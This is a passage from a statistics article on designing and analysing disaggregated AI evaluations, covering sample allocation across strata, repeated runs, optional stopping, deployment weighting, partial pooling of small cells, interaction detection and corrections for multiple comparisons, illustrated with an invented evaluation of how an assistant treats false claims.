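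The items in the invented evaluation also share sources, because its three languages use translations of the same claims. The 600 health items therefore contain at most 200 different claims. Miller gives a comparable case, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, where accounting for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That implies a correlation, ρ, of about 0.28. ρ should be lower for an effect, since subtracting one version from the other removes much of a claim's difficulty. The invented example uses a ρ of zero for its standard errors. With a ρ of 0.1, the standard error for a domain would be 2.0 points. The standard errors for cells would not change, provided each claim appears only once in a cell.

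Strata that the evaluators fix in advance do not count as shared sources. Qiu also drew samples from a benchmark with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each sample included only 12 random combinations, scores varied almost three times as much as when every sample had the same mix. The invented evaluation always includes its four domains in equal numbers, so differences between them would matter only if the evaluators wanted to draw conclusions about untested domains.

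Near-duplicates are harder to handle when nobody has recorded where the items came from. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts with similar meanings in four sets of attacks on language models. They estimate that counting every prompt as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method counts each group as a single item, which is right only if the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt in the group.

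### More questions or more repetitions

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators can also run every item several times. Repetition averages out the variation between answers to one item, but not the variation between items. With K runs of each item,

standard error² = (variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

If half of the 0.20 variance came from differences between items and half from differences between runs of the same item, running the 600 health items ten times each would lower the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.35. More runs could not bring it below 1.29, the same standard error as running 1,200 items once each. The evaluators have to average the ten runs of each item before calculating the standard error. If they treated the 6,000 results as independent, they would report 0.6 points, less than half the correct figure.

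When new items cost nothing, one run per item is best, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows. When items are expensive to write, the best number of runs is

K = √[(variance between runs / variance between items) × (cost of an item / cost of a run)]

If writing an item costs $10 and running and scoring a pair costs $0.10, this gives ten runs. Writing 600 items and running each ten times would cost $6,600. Getting the same precision from single runs would take about 1,090 items and cost about $11,000.

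Published results seem to conflict on how much repeating questions helps. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a pilot to allocate the same budget, which went mostly to new questions. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between repeated answers to a question was usually larger than variation between questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, averaging over repetitions cut the standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

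The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. The MMLU study estimated a level, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Wang estimated differences, which cancel out much of the effect of question difficulty. Repeated runs should therefore help more when estimating a paired effect than a level, and a pilot of 50 items with five runs each would show roughly how much more.

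Evaluators can run some items more often than others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed number of outputs between new tasks and repetitions of selected ones. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model, their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. Miller advises against reducing variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the behavior being tested and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repetition cannot remove.

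### Dividing a fixed budget between strata

Deployment weights are the shares of real use that fall in each stratum. Suppose they are 15% for health, 10% for law, 15% for money and 60% for coding. The evaluators could divide their 2,400 items in several ways:

| Allocation | Health | Law | Money | Coding | Standard error, law | Standard error, coding | Standard error, usage-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
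| Equal | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Proportional to use | 360 | 240 | 360 | 1,440 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 400 each, the rest by use | 520 | 480 | 520 | 880 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Proportional allocation gives the most precise average here, but the smallest detectable effect in law rises from 5.1 points to 8.1. Equal allocation suits a claim about every domain. If the variances differed, the evaluators would need item counts proportional to the variances to get the same precision in every domain. The mixed allocation is a good compromise for a company that wants both an average and four separate results.

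Neyman allocation makes the number of items n in a stratum proportional to the stratum's weight times its standard deviation σ. This minimizes the variance of the weighted average, which is the sum of weight² × σ²/n over the strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both Neyman and proportional allocation, and shows that proportional allocation instead minimizes a worst-case bound on the error, which doesn't require knowing the standard deviations.

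In the invented evaluation, the standard deviation is about 0.44 in every domain, so the two rules give nearly the same sample sizes. Even if the two versions of coding items got different verdicts only 5% of the time, Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error of the average only from 0.68 to 0.64 points. It would also take items away from coding, where the evaluators might want a separate result.

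Evaluators also have to estimate the standard deviations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated them from how consistently a smaller model answered the same questions. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of the smaller model's answers varied, then compared the allocations over five budgets. As a percentage of the error from simple random sampling, the average squared error was 90.9% for equal allocation, 91.4% for proportional allocation, 83.7% for their version of Neyman allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. At one budget the estimated values did better than the true ones, so small differences between these figures probably reflect randomness in the simulation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes an alternative that learns the standard deviations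 while sampling. These methods are designed for one overall estimate, so evaluators who also want a result for every stratum should set a minimum number of items for each.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators can also decide on the sample size during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. As results come in, optstop updates a statistical model that uses partial pooling, which means each item's estimate also draws on results from related items. It then calculates a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. When the interval is narrower than a chosen width, the program stops repeating an item or testing a whole group of items. It also stops when more data barely narrows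 the interval. If the success rate seems to be below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width, to reduce the risk of stopping before a rare success appears.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, and each item was run ten times. Pilditch completed every run and recorded where optstop would have stopped. With a target width of 5 points, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores would have changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. Checked individually against a limit of 2 points, the results were inconclusive for three settings, but the nine together showed no meaningful bias.

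Designs with fewer items or runs would save less. The experiment compared each shortened run with a full run on the same items, so it doesn't show how well the intervals cover the true value for new items. In a separate simulation, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The method also requires items to be in random order, since a test that began with the easy ones could stop too soon.

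In a disaggregated evaluation, each stratum has to be its own group, because otherwise a precise overall estimate could end the test before a small stratum had enough items. Stopping early would save few items in the invented evaluation, because a 97% interval 5 points wide for one domain's effect requires about 1,500 items and each domain has only 600.

Stopping as soon as an effect becomes significant is a bad rule because every look at the results is another chance for a false positive. Kotawala calculated that, on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, a test that stays valid under constant checking needs about 2.15 times as many questions as an ordinary one.

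### When the weights decide the sign

With equal weights, the four domain effects average +2.5 points. With the deployment weights, the average is negative:

0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.60 × (−5) = −0.95

With 600 items per domain, the average of about −1.0 has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the evaluators can't conclude that the assistant is harder on its users on average. But the 95% interval, from −3.3 to +1.4, excludes the equally weighted average of +2.5, so it would be wrong to report that average as the effect on the company's users.

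Model rankings depend on weights in the same way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a benchmark can also rank two models in the wrong order if its mix of easy and hard questions differs from that of the intended use.

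### Where the weights come from

The best source for the weights is usually a random sample of the assistant's own logs, sorted into strata by people or by a model whose work people have checked for errors. Before launch, a company can use a trial with real users or the logs of a similar product.

The invented test concerns false claims, so its weights should be shares of the false claims that users make, not shares of conversations. If 60% of conversations are about coding, but only 5% of those contain a false claim compared with 20% in the other domains, coding accounts for 27% of the false claims. Weighting by false claims changes the average effect from −1.0 points to +2.4. A company that cares most about harm might also give health more weight, but it should report that average separately because it no longer describes typical use.

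A new model can change the weights, because users may change their prompts in response to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) studies this behavior and divides the difference between the old and new model into a performance effect, measured on the old prompts, and a composition effect, caused by the change in prompts. The comparison reverses if the composition effect is larger than the performance effect and has the opposite sign. In the invented example, if coding's share fell from 60% to 45% and the other domains grew in proportion, the average would move from −1.0 to +0.6 even though the assistant behaved exactly as before in every domain. Evaluators therefore need to update the weights after a release and compare the two models under both the old and new weights.

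If the weights are unknown, the evaluators can calculate the average over a plausible range. With the other three domains in the same proportions as before, the average is positive when coding makes up less than about 51% of the claims and negative above that. If the evaluators know only that coding's share is between 30% and 70%, the average could be anywhere from +2.1 to −2.0 points, so they should not claim that it is positive or negative. If all four effects had the same sign, the average would have that sign under any weights.

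An equally weighted average depends on how the designers defined the strata, so equal weights are not a neutral choice when usage is unknown. If they had split coding into web development and data analysis, each with an effect of −5, the average would be +1.0 instead of +2.5.

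## Estimating small intersectional cells

Some cells stay too small to estimate alone, however carefully evaluators divide their budget. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, illustrates this with hospital records of diabetes patients. A sample of 5,000 patients includes 2,689 women. Of these, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those over 80 are Hispanic. Dividing the sample by two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups. Eight groups have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

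The AI system in this example refers patients to extra care after they leave the hospital. If it referred one of the six Hispanic women over 80, the observed rate would be 17%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 56%. That interval is so wide that the system could be referring this group less often or more often than others.

### Dropping, merging or collecting more

Many evaluators leave small groups out, so nobody finds out how the system treats them. Others merge these groups into a category such as "other". In the invented evaluation, merging the two stakes levels would put 100 items in each cell and lower the standard error from 6.3 points to 4.5, but opposite effects at the two levels would cancel out.

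More data is the best remedy when evaluators can get it. A random sample would need about 83,000 patients to include 100 Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators who write their own items can add them to any cell, though few have the resources to do so for all 48.

Software can produce some of these items. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) created 479,066 items by adding attributes to existing fairness tests, so that "female employee" became "older female employee", and linked each new item to its original. GPT-5.2 rejected edits that changed the task or made no sense, and experts audited a random tenth of the rest and accepted 93.5% of that sample. However, the new items reuse the events and wording of the old ones, so evaluators should treat them as sharing a source.

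The remaining option is to use a statistical model that estimates each cell partly from data on related cells. Survey statisticians developed such models, called small area estimation, for surveys with many respondents overall but few in each district. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies them to AI evaluation, where cells can be extremely small. In the data behind *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial.

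### Partial pooling step by step

An evaluator could estimate a health cell from its own 50 items, which is noisy, or assign it the average of all health cells, which ignores any real difference. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose high-stakes health questions from Swahili-speaking laypeople show an effect of −9 points, although the health average is +6. The evaluators proceed as follows:

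1. They calculate the cell's standard error, which is 6.3 points.
2. They estimate the true spread, meaning the standard deviation of the true effects across health cells. Observed effects vary more than true ones because they include sampling error, so the evaluators subtract it: spread² = variance of the observed effects − standard error². If the 12 observed health effects have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, the true spread is about 4.
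3. They calculate the weight of the cell's own data: spread² / (spread² + standard error²) = 16 / (16 + 39.7) ≈ 0.29.
4. They combine the two estimates: 0.29 × (−9) + 0.71 × (+6) ≈ +1.7 points.
5. They calculate the remaining uncertainty: √weight × standard error ≈ 3.4 points.

The pooled estimate is half a standard error above zero, which leaves a 31% chance that the true effect is negative. Without this cell's items, that chance would be 7% under the same model. An evaluator who used only the cell's 50 items, and considered every effect equally likely beforehand, would put it at 92%.

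The estimate for a larger cell depends more on that cell's own result. With 200 items, the weight on that result would be 0.62. Herlihy and colleagues derive the general formulas for cells of unequal size. The method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the average and the spread from the data.

If the true effects really do follow a bell curve with a spread of 4 points, the typical error is 6.3 points for the cells' own estimates, 4.0 for the domain average and 3.4 for the pooled estimates. The gain depends on knowing the spread, and the answer for this cell is very sensitive to it:

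| True spread (points) | Weight of the cell's own data | Pooled estimate (points) | Chance that the true effect is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | +4.6 | under 1% |
| 4 | 0.29 | +1.7 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.62 | −3.3 | 74% |

Twelve cells are too few to estimate the spread well. Even if the true spread were 4 points, the formula in step 2 would give an estimate of zero or less in about a quarter of tests. The evaluators would then assign every health cell the domain average.

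### How pooling can hide a reversal

Suppose the true effect in this cell is −9, meaning that the assistant is harder on these users than on the third party. With a weight of 0.29, the pooled estimate is negative only if the cell's own estimate falls below −14.9, which would happen in 18% of tests. The pooled estimate would therefore have the wrong sign in 82% of tests, compared with 8% for the unpooled estimate.

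Statisticians have known about this trade-off since the 1960s. The James–Stein estimator, a forerunner of partial pooling, moves all the estimates toward a common value by the same proportion. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) gives an example with ten hospitals, in which such pooling lowers the total expected squared error from 10 to 4.5. That reduction applies to the total and not to each hospital, since no method can beat every hospital's own estimate whatever the true values are. Pooling gives worse estimates for the unusual ones. In the invented example, it makes the expected error larger for any cell whose true effect is more than 8.5 points from the domain average. If the bell curve is right, only about 3% of cells are that far away, but they are the ones it is most important for a disaggregated evaluation to find.

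*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off by simulating a drug that works in most patients but not in one subgroup. In that subgroup, the typical error was 0.20 for the subgroup's own estimate, 0.41 for the average over all patients and 0.22 for a partially pooled estimate. Partial pooling made the drug look slightly effective there. But for whichever subgroup had the worst estimate, partial pooling reduced the typical error from 0.40 to 0.27, and it correctly identified the worst subgroup in 63% of simulations instead of 51%.

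Evaluators have good reason to pool, but they should report the raw estimate, the pooled estimate, both intervals and the number of items side by side. A reader who sees "−9 raw, +1.7 pooled, 95% interval −4.9 to +8.3, 50 items" will understand that the direction is unknown. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), who introduced the *SureMap* pooling method for disaggregated evaluation, warn that pooled estimates understate disparities and can make a system look fairer than it is. They say it is extremely important to examine the intervals too.

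Evaluators can also limit how far pooling may move an estimate. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) discusses these "limited translation" estimators, which limit the largest error for any single cell. With a limit of one standard error, pooling could raise the estimate of −9 to at most −2.7, so it would stay negative. The drawback is that pooling improves estimates less for ordinary cells with unlucky samples.

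Testing the fit of the pooling model can reveal a cell that doesn't belong with the others, but it seldom shows conclusively whether one small cell belongs. Under the model, observed effects in health have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and this cell is 15 points below the average. At least one of 12 cells would be that far from the average 42% of the time, so the result doesn't contradict the model. More items would resolve the question. If the cell had 400 items and its observed effect were still −9 points, the pooled estimate would be −5.4 points, with over a 99% chance that the true effect is negative.

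### Structured regression

Pooling toward one average treats all health cells as equally similar, but high-stakes questions from Swahili-speaking laypeople probably resemble the same questions from Swahili-speaking professionals more than they resemble low-stakes questions in English. If the effect is low in Swahili generally, the evaluators should pool the cell toward a number lower than +6.

Structured regression does this. Herlihy and colleagues predict each group's result as a sum:

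prediction = constant + gender term + age term + race term + terms for medical history and outcomes + the group's own term

They use 42 identity features: 32 for the groups, four each for race and age, and two for gender. Seven more describe the patients in each group, such as the average number of hospital stays in the previous year. Because every group has its own term, the regression could reproduce all the raw results exactly, and it would then improve nothing. Regularization prevents this by charging for every term. The fitting procedure minimizes

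Σ (prediction − raw result)² / standard error² + λ × Σ |term|

The division gives larger groups more influence. The second sum is the penalty. In this form of regression, called the lasso, a term stays at zero unless it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Every group keeps its raw result when λ is zero, and all groups get the same average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the regression on nine tenths of the data, check its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth.

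The usual confidence intervals would be too narrow because the lasso penalty biases the estimates by design. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso to select terms, refit the regression while penalizing only the terms it did not select, and repeat the procedure on resampled errors to see how much the results vary.

They tested the method by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drawing 20 samples of 5,000. For six measures, including accuracy and the share of patients referred, they compared each estimate with the value in the full population. Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes had similar errors, and all three were much more accurate than the raw results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in these small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger ones. A fourth method, model-based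 metrics, which models the system's risk scores and calculates every measure from them, was clearly less accurate than the other three.

The intervals improved less than the estimates. Those from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should, but they were at most 20% narrower than the raw ones. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value too often. Evaluators who don't want to fit a regression can still improve the intervals for raw results by using a single variance for all groups, divided by each group's size. Herlihy and colleagues found that this made the intervals accurate, whereas estimating the variance separately in each group made them too narrow.

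*SureMap* also uses additive terms, but tunes a separate amount of pooling for each attribute and for their combinations. On the diabetes data and on census data, Khodak and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than structured regression and the other methods they tried. On speech recognition, it only matched a variant of James–Stein. Most of the improvement came from the overall average and the single attributes, while terms for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

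Adding data from other sources helped more. Khodak and colleagues considered a setting where several customers test the same AI system on their own users and share only each group's average and count. For a model that predicts income, pooling over 50 states and territories halved the estimation error in the typical state and increased it in only two. Product teams at the company in the invented evaluation could share results in the same way.

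### Testing the fit

Herlihy and colleagues also use regression to study what explains the differences between groups. They fit the regression with and without extra terms, then use an F-test to check whether those terms improve the fit by more than chance would. In the diabetes data, gender, age and race improved the predictions of accuracy, the share of patients referred, and the rate of false alarms, even after the regression accounted for medical history. They did not improve the predictions of how often the system missed a patient who later returned to the hospital, but the intervals for that measure were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues call the data inconclusive rather than evidence of equal treatment.

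The same test can check whether the effects of race and gender are additive. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed the error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips and found a highly significant interaction, meaning that the error rates for combinations of race and gender differed from the sum of the separate effects. But the clips came from only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues first averaged the error rates across each speaker's clips, race and gender still mattered, but an additive regression explained the results, with no evidence of an interaction.

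The F-test can also indicate an interaction that doesn't exist. Herlihy and colleagues simulated data in which the number of diagnoses alone determined each group's result. The tests correctly showed that age and race added nothing individually, but indicated a highly significant interaction between the two. One possible reason is that the regression used each group's average number of diagnoses in the sample, which in small groups can be far from the true average. A significant interaction is also a reason to check for missing or badly measured variables.

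### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Empirical Bayes treats one estimate of the spread as exact. A hierarchical Bayesian model instead averages over many possible spreads, weighting each by how well it fits the data. For the invented health cell, it would average over the rows of the table above, which would widen the interval.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide a method and software for doing this with AI evaluations. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and designed it partly for agent tests, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and a group may have fewer than 20 results. Their basic model has three levels:

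- The number of correct answers in a domain depends on the domain's success rate p.
- Each domain has a score on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the rate between 0% and 100%.
- The domain scores come from a bell curve whose average and spread the model also estimates.

The evaluator has to specify priors in advance, which are assumptions about which values are plausible for the average and the spread. The software then draws thousands of combinations of values that fit both the priors and the data, in four independent runs. If the runs disagree, the results are unusable. Evaluators can also fit several models, such as one with language effects and one without, and compare how well each is expected to predict new data.

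Luettgau and colleagues used HiBayES to analyze 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw averages because there was so much data. Its estimate of overall performance was about 66% because it gave the two domains equal weight, whereas a simple average of all the answers would be about 78%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticize HiBayES for leaving out how often people use each domain. Their model weights the domains by use in deployment and reports the range of results across a set of priors.

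Priors matter most in small cells. The HiBayES example assumes that the spread between domains is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. Coding and reasoning differ by 37 points, but the example's thousands of answers outweighed the assumption. In a cell with 20 answers and a success rate near 50%, a spread of 0.2 would give the cell's own data a weight of about 0.17. Evaluators should rerun the analysis with a wider prior and report any cell whose result changes.

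Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two results as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This is a poor rule for small cells, because the interval for a ten-item cell is so wide that it may well contain that of a much larger cell, even if the model behaves quite differently in the two.

Other comparisons favor hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of a model's reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. It concluded that statistical models of this family give similar estimates with narrower intervals when their assumptions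 are correct. They need more assumptions than simple averages do, but evaluators can check some of those assumptions.

### Does a combination have an effect beyond its parts?

To learn whether a combination of attributes itself matters, an evaluator has to compare the cell's effect with the sum the separate attributes would predict. The difference is the interaction. In the invented evaluation, the overall effect is +2.5 points and the health effect is +6, which is 3.5 higher. Suppose the Swahili effect is +5.5, or 3 points higher than the overall effect. Without an interaction, health questions in Swahili should show an effect of 2.5 + 3.5 + 3 = +9 points.

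Many audits instead report an intersectional effect when a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Here they would report one because +9 is larger than both +6 and +5.5, even though the attributes don't interact. This rule can also miss real interactions. If the Swahili effect were zero, addition would predict +3.5 for health questions in Swahili. An observed effect of +5.5 would be 2 points above that prediction, but the audits would not report it because it is smaller than +6.

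If the effects are additive, fixing the assistant's behavior in health and in Swahili separately will also fix the combination. Fixing an interaction requires data or training aimed at the combination. An effect of +9 harms users equally in either case. Microsoft's results in *Gender Shades* are far from additive. Adding the effects of skin type and gender, based on the other three groups, would predict an error rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%.

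Interactions are hard to detect. With 200 items on health in Swahili, the interaction estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the evaluators could reliably detect only an interaction of 6.3 points or more.

### Searching for interactions with Addis

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Addis, a method for searching many combinations of identities for interactions. The researchers tested it on 10,000 invented descriptions of Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Language models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The researchers then examined all 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and queer, that at least 50 of the people shared.

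A pair's result is therefore a profile of ratings. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects add, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, farther than those for either identity alone. When two such shifts are equally large, their combination counts as an effect under the "worse than each alone" rule whenever the angle between them is below 120 degrees, even if there is no interaction.

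Addis starts with a regression that has a term for each identity but none for combinations. It then measures how far the average profile for each pair of identities is from the regression's prediction.

To see how large this distance could be by chance, Rahul and colleagues create 2,000 artificial datasets. They keep every person's predicted ratings and randomly flip the sign of the person's residual, the part that the regression did not explain. A real interaction pushes the residuals of a pair in the same direction, so random flips cancel it, while the effects of the single identities remain. Earlier audits instead tested significance under the assumption that identity has no effect at all. Rahul and colleagues also create datasets under this assumption by shuffling the identities among the people. Shuffling removes the single effects too, so almost any real bias looks like an interaction.

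Small pairs have larger distances by chance. Addis therefore converts each distance into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that pair's average in the artificial data. It records the largest z-score in each artificial dataset and flags a real pair only if its z-score exceeds 95% of these maxima. The chance of falsely flagging any of the 738 pairs should then be about 5%.

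Rahul and colleagues checked this on synthetic data without interactions, and then on data to which they had added interactions of known size:

| Distance measured from | Artificial data made by | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average person, compared with each identity alone | Shuffling identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
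| The average person, compared with each identity alone | Flipping residuals | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| The additive prediction (Addis) | Flipping residuals | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Flipping the residuals removes nearly all the false flags from the old rule, but the rule still misses two thirds of the interactions. It mainly finds those that push a pair farther in the direction of its combined shift. When Rahul and colleagues planted moderate interactions at a right angle to that shift, the old rule found none of them and Addis found 53%. The comparison in the table somewhat favors Addis, because the planted pattern consisted of pairs that Addis had already flagged in real answers.

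Addis is weaker when an interaction affects only one questionnaire item, because the other 81 dilute it. It found 53% of such cases. Separate regressions for each item found 97%, but only about half of their flags were correct. The invented evaluation has a single score, so neither dilution nor right angles can occur. An ordinary regression with interaction terms would be enough there, provided the evaluators correct for the number of pairs they test.

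In the answers of 13 open models, Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The old rule flagged 52 pairs even with a comparable correction for multiple tests, and only about nine pairs were flagged by both. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest source of interactions in every model. The individual shifts were small. For example, a typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points less anxious, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two identities would predict. In most models, rewording the prompts shrank or eliminated this difference. Only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared in a fresh sample, although the three most consistent pairs nearly always did.

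Addis could not test 47 combinations of caste and class because they had fewer than 50 people each. For one of these, Rahul and colleagues wrote four versions of each description, changing the caste from Brahmin to Dalit, the class from rich to poor, both or neither. The interaction is then

both changed − only caste changed − only class changed + neither changed

Everything else about the person cancels out, much as it does in the paired items of the invented evaluation. In 12 of the 13 models, this interaction was larger than the one the researchers used for comparison, which came from a pair of minor changes. When evaluators suspect a problem in a particular small cell, sets of matched items like these are likely to be more useful than a model that pools the cell with others.

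### Interactions that come from the scale

Addis controls its errors less well when answers are whole numbers, as they are in most questionnaires. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The rounded answers interact although the underlying scores add up. On rounded synthetic data, Rahul and colleagues compared Addis with three established methods:

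| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Separate regression for each item | 99% | 59% | 20% |
| MAIHDA, which partially pools every cell toward the additive prediction | 97% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA, which tests two whole attributes at once | 73% | 73% | 2% |

The 20% figure excludes flags for pairs in which rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. Including them, as the researchers' preregistered plan literally required, raises the figure to 40%. The researchers recommend confirming any single flagged pair with a model designed for ordered categories.

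Percentages cause a similar problem. Suppose that hearing a claim from the user rather than a third party raises the assistant's log-odds of endorsing it by 0.3 in every domain. In law, where the assistant endorses 16% of third parties' claims, its endorsement rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points. In coding, where it endorses 45%, the rate would rise by 7.5 points. An evaluator working in percentage points would therefore find an interaction with domain that is absent in log-odds. Evaluators should choose the scale in their preregistered plan and report whether an interaction persists on the other one. The choice of scale cannot change the direction of an effect within a cell, because a higher endorsement rate always means higher log-odds.

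## Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the invented assistant treated users and third parties identically in all 48 cells. If the evaluators tested each cell separately at a 5% false positive rate, they would get 2.4 false positives on average. The chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. False positives can go in either direction, so in about half of such evaluations the assistant would seem to favor the user in at least one cell and the third party in another.

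The classic warning comes from medicine. According to *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, Richard Peto and Peter Sleight thought aspirin might help when they planned the heart-attack trial ISIS-2. In the 1988 results, which covered 17,187 patients, 9.4% of those on aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those on a placebo. The investigators also divided the patients by star sign. For people born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13), while for the other ten signs it lowered them by 28% (standard error 5).

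The gap between those two figures is roughly 2.7 standard errors, which would look convincing if someone had predicted it. But there are 66 ways to pick two of the twelve signs, and nobody had a reason to pick Gemini and Libra before seeing the death counts. The investigators published the result to show readers how little to trust such subgroups.

### Two error rates

A correction limits an error rate over a family of tests, meaning a set of comparisons that the evaluators treat together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among all positive results. If an evaluator reports 20 positive results and one is false, the evaluator has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the positive results are false. If no effect in the family is real, the two rates are equal, because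 every positive result is then false.

The evaluators should choose which error rate to control based on what the company will do with a positive result. If a single bad cell would stop the launch in Swahili, they should control the family-wise error rate. If they would only write more items for the cells that stand out, they can control the false discovery rate, since a false positive would only lead them to write some unneeded items.

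### Three corrections on one list

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Suppose six tests give the p-values below, five of them under 0.05. Each correction compares them with different limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
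| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Effects accepted | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests and compares each p-value with the result, 0.05/6. Only the first p-value passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are correlated.

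Holm first compares the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's limit of 0.05/6. After each significant result, it divides by one test fewer, so the second limit is 0.05/5 and the third is 0.05/4. It stops at the first p-value that misses its limit, which here is 0.027. Holm still controls the same error rate as Bonferroni. If the first discovery is real, only five tests can still produce a false positive, so dividing by five is enough. If it is false, the family already contains an error, and further errors don't change the family-wise rate.

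Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It starts at the bottom of the table and moves up to the first p-value that is no larger than rank × 0.05/6, which here is the fourth, 0.031. That result and all those above it count as discoveries, including the third, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit of 0.025. With a cutoff of 0.031, six tests would produce at most 6 × 0.031 ≈ 0.19 false positives on average, or about 5% of the four discoveries. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones.

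In the invented evaluation, the p-values for the domain effects are 0.0009 for health, 0.006 each for money and coding, and 0.028 for law. With four tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0125, so every effect except law is significant. Under Holm, all four are significant, because law has the largest p-value and is therefore tested last, against a limit of 0.05. Holm never yields fewer significant effects than Bonferroni, so evaluators who only need to know which effects are significant have no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

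### What correction costs in a small cell

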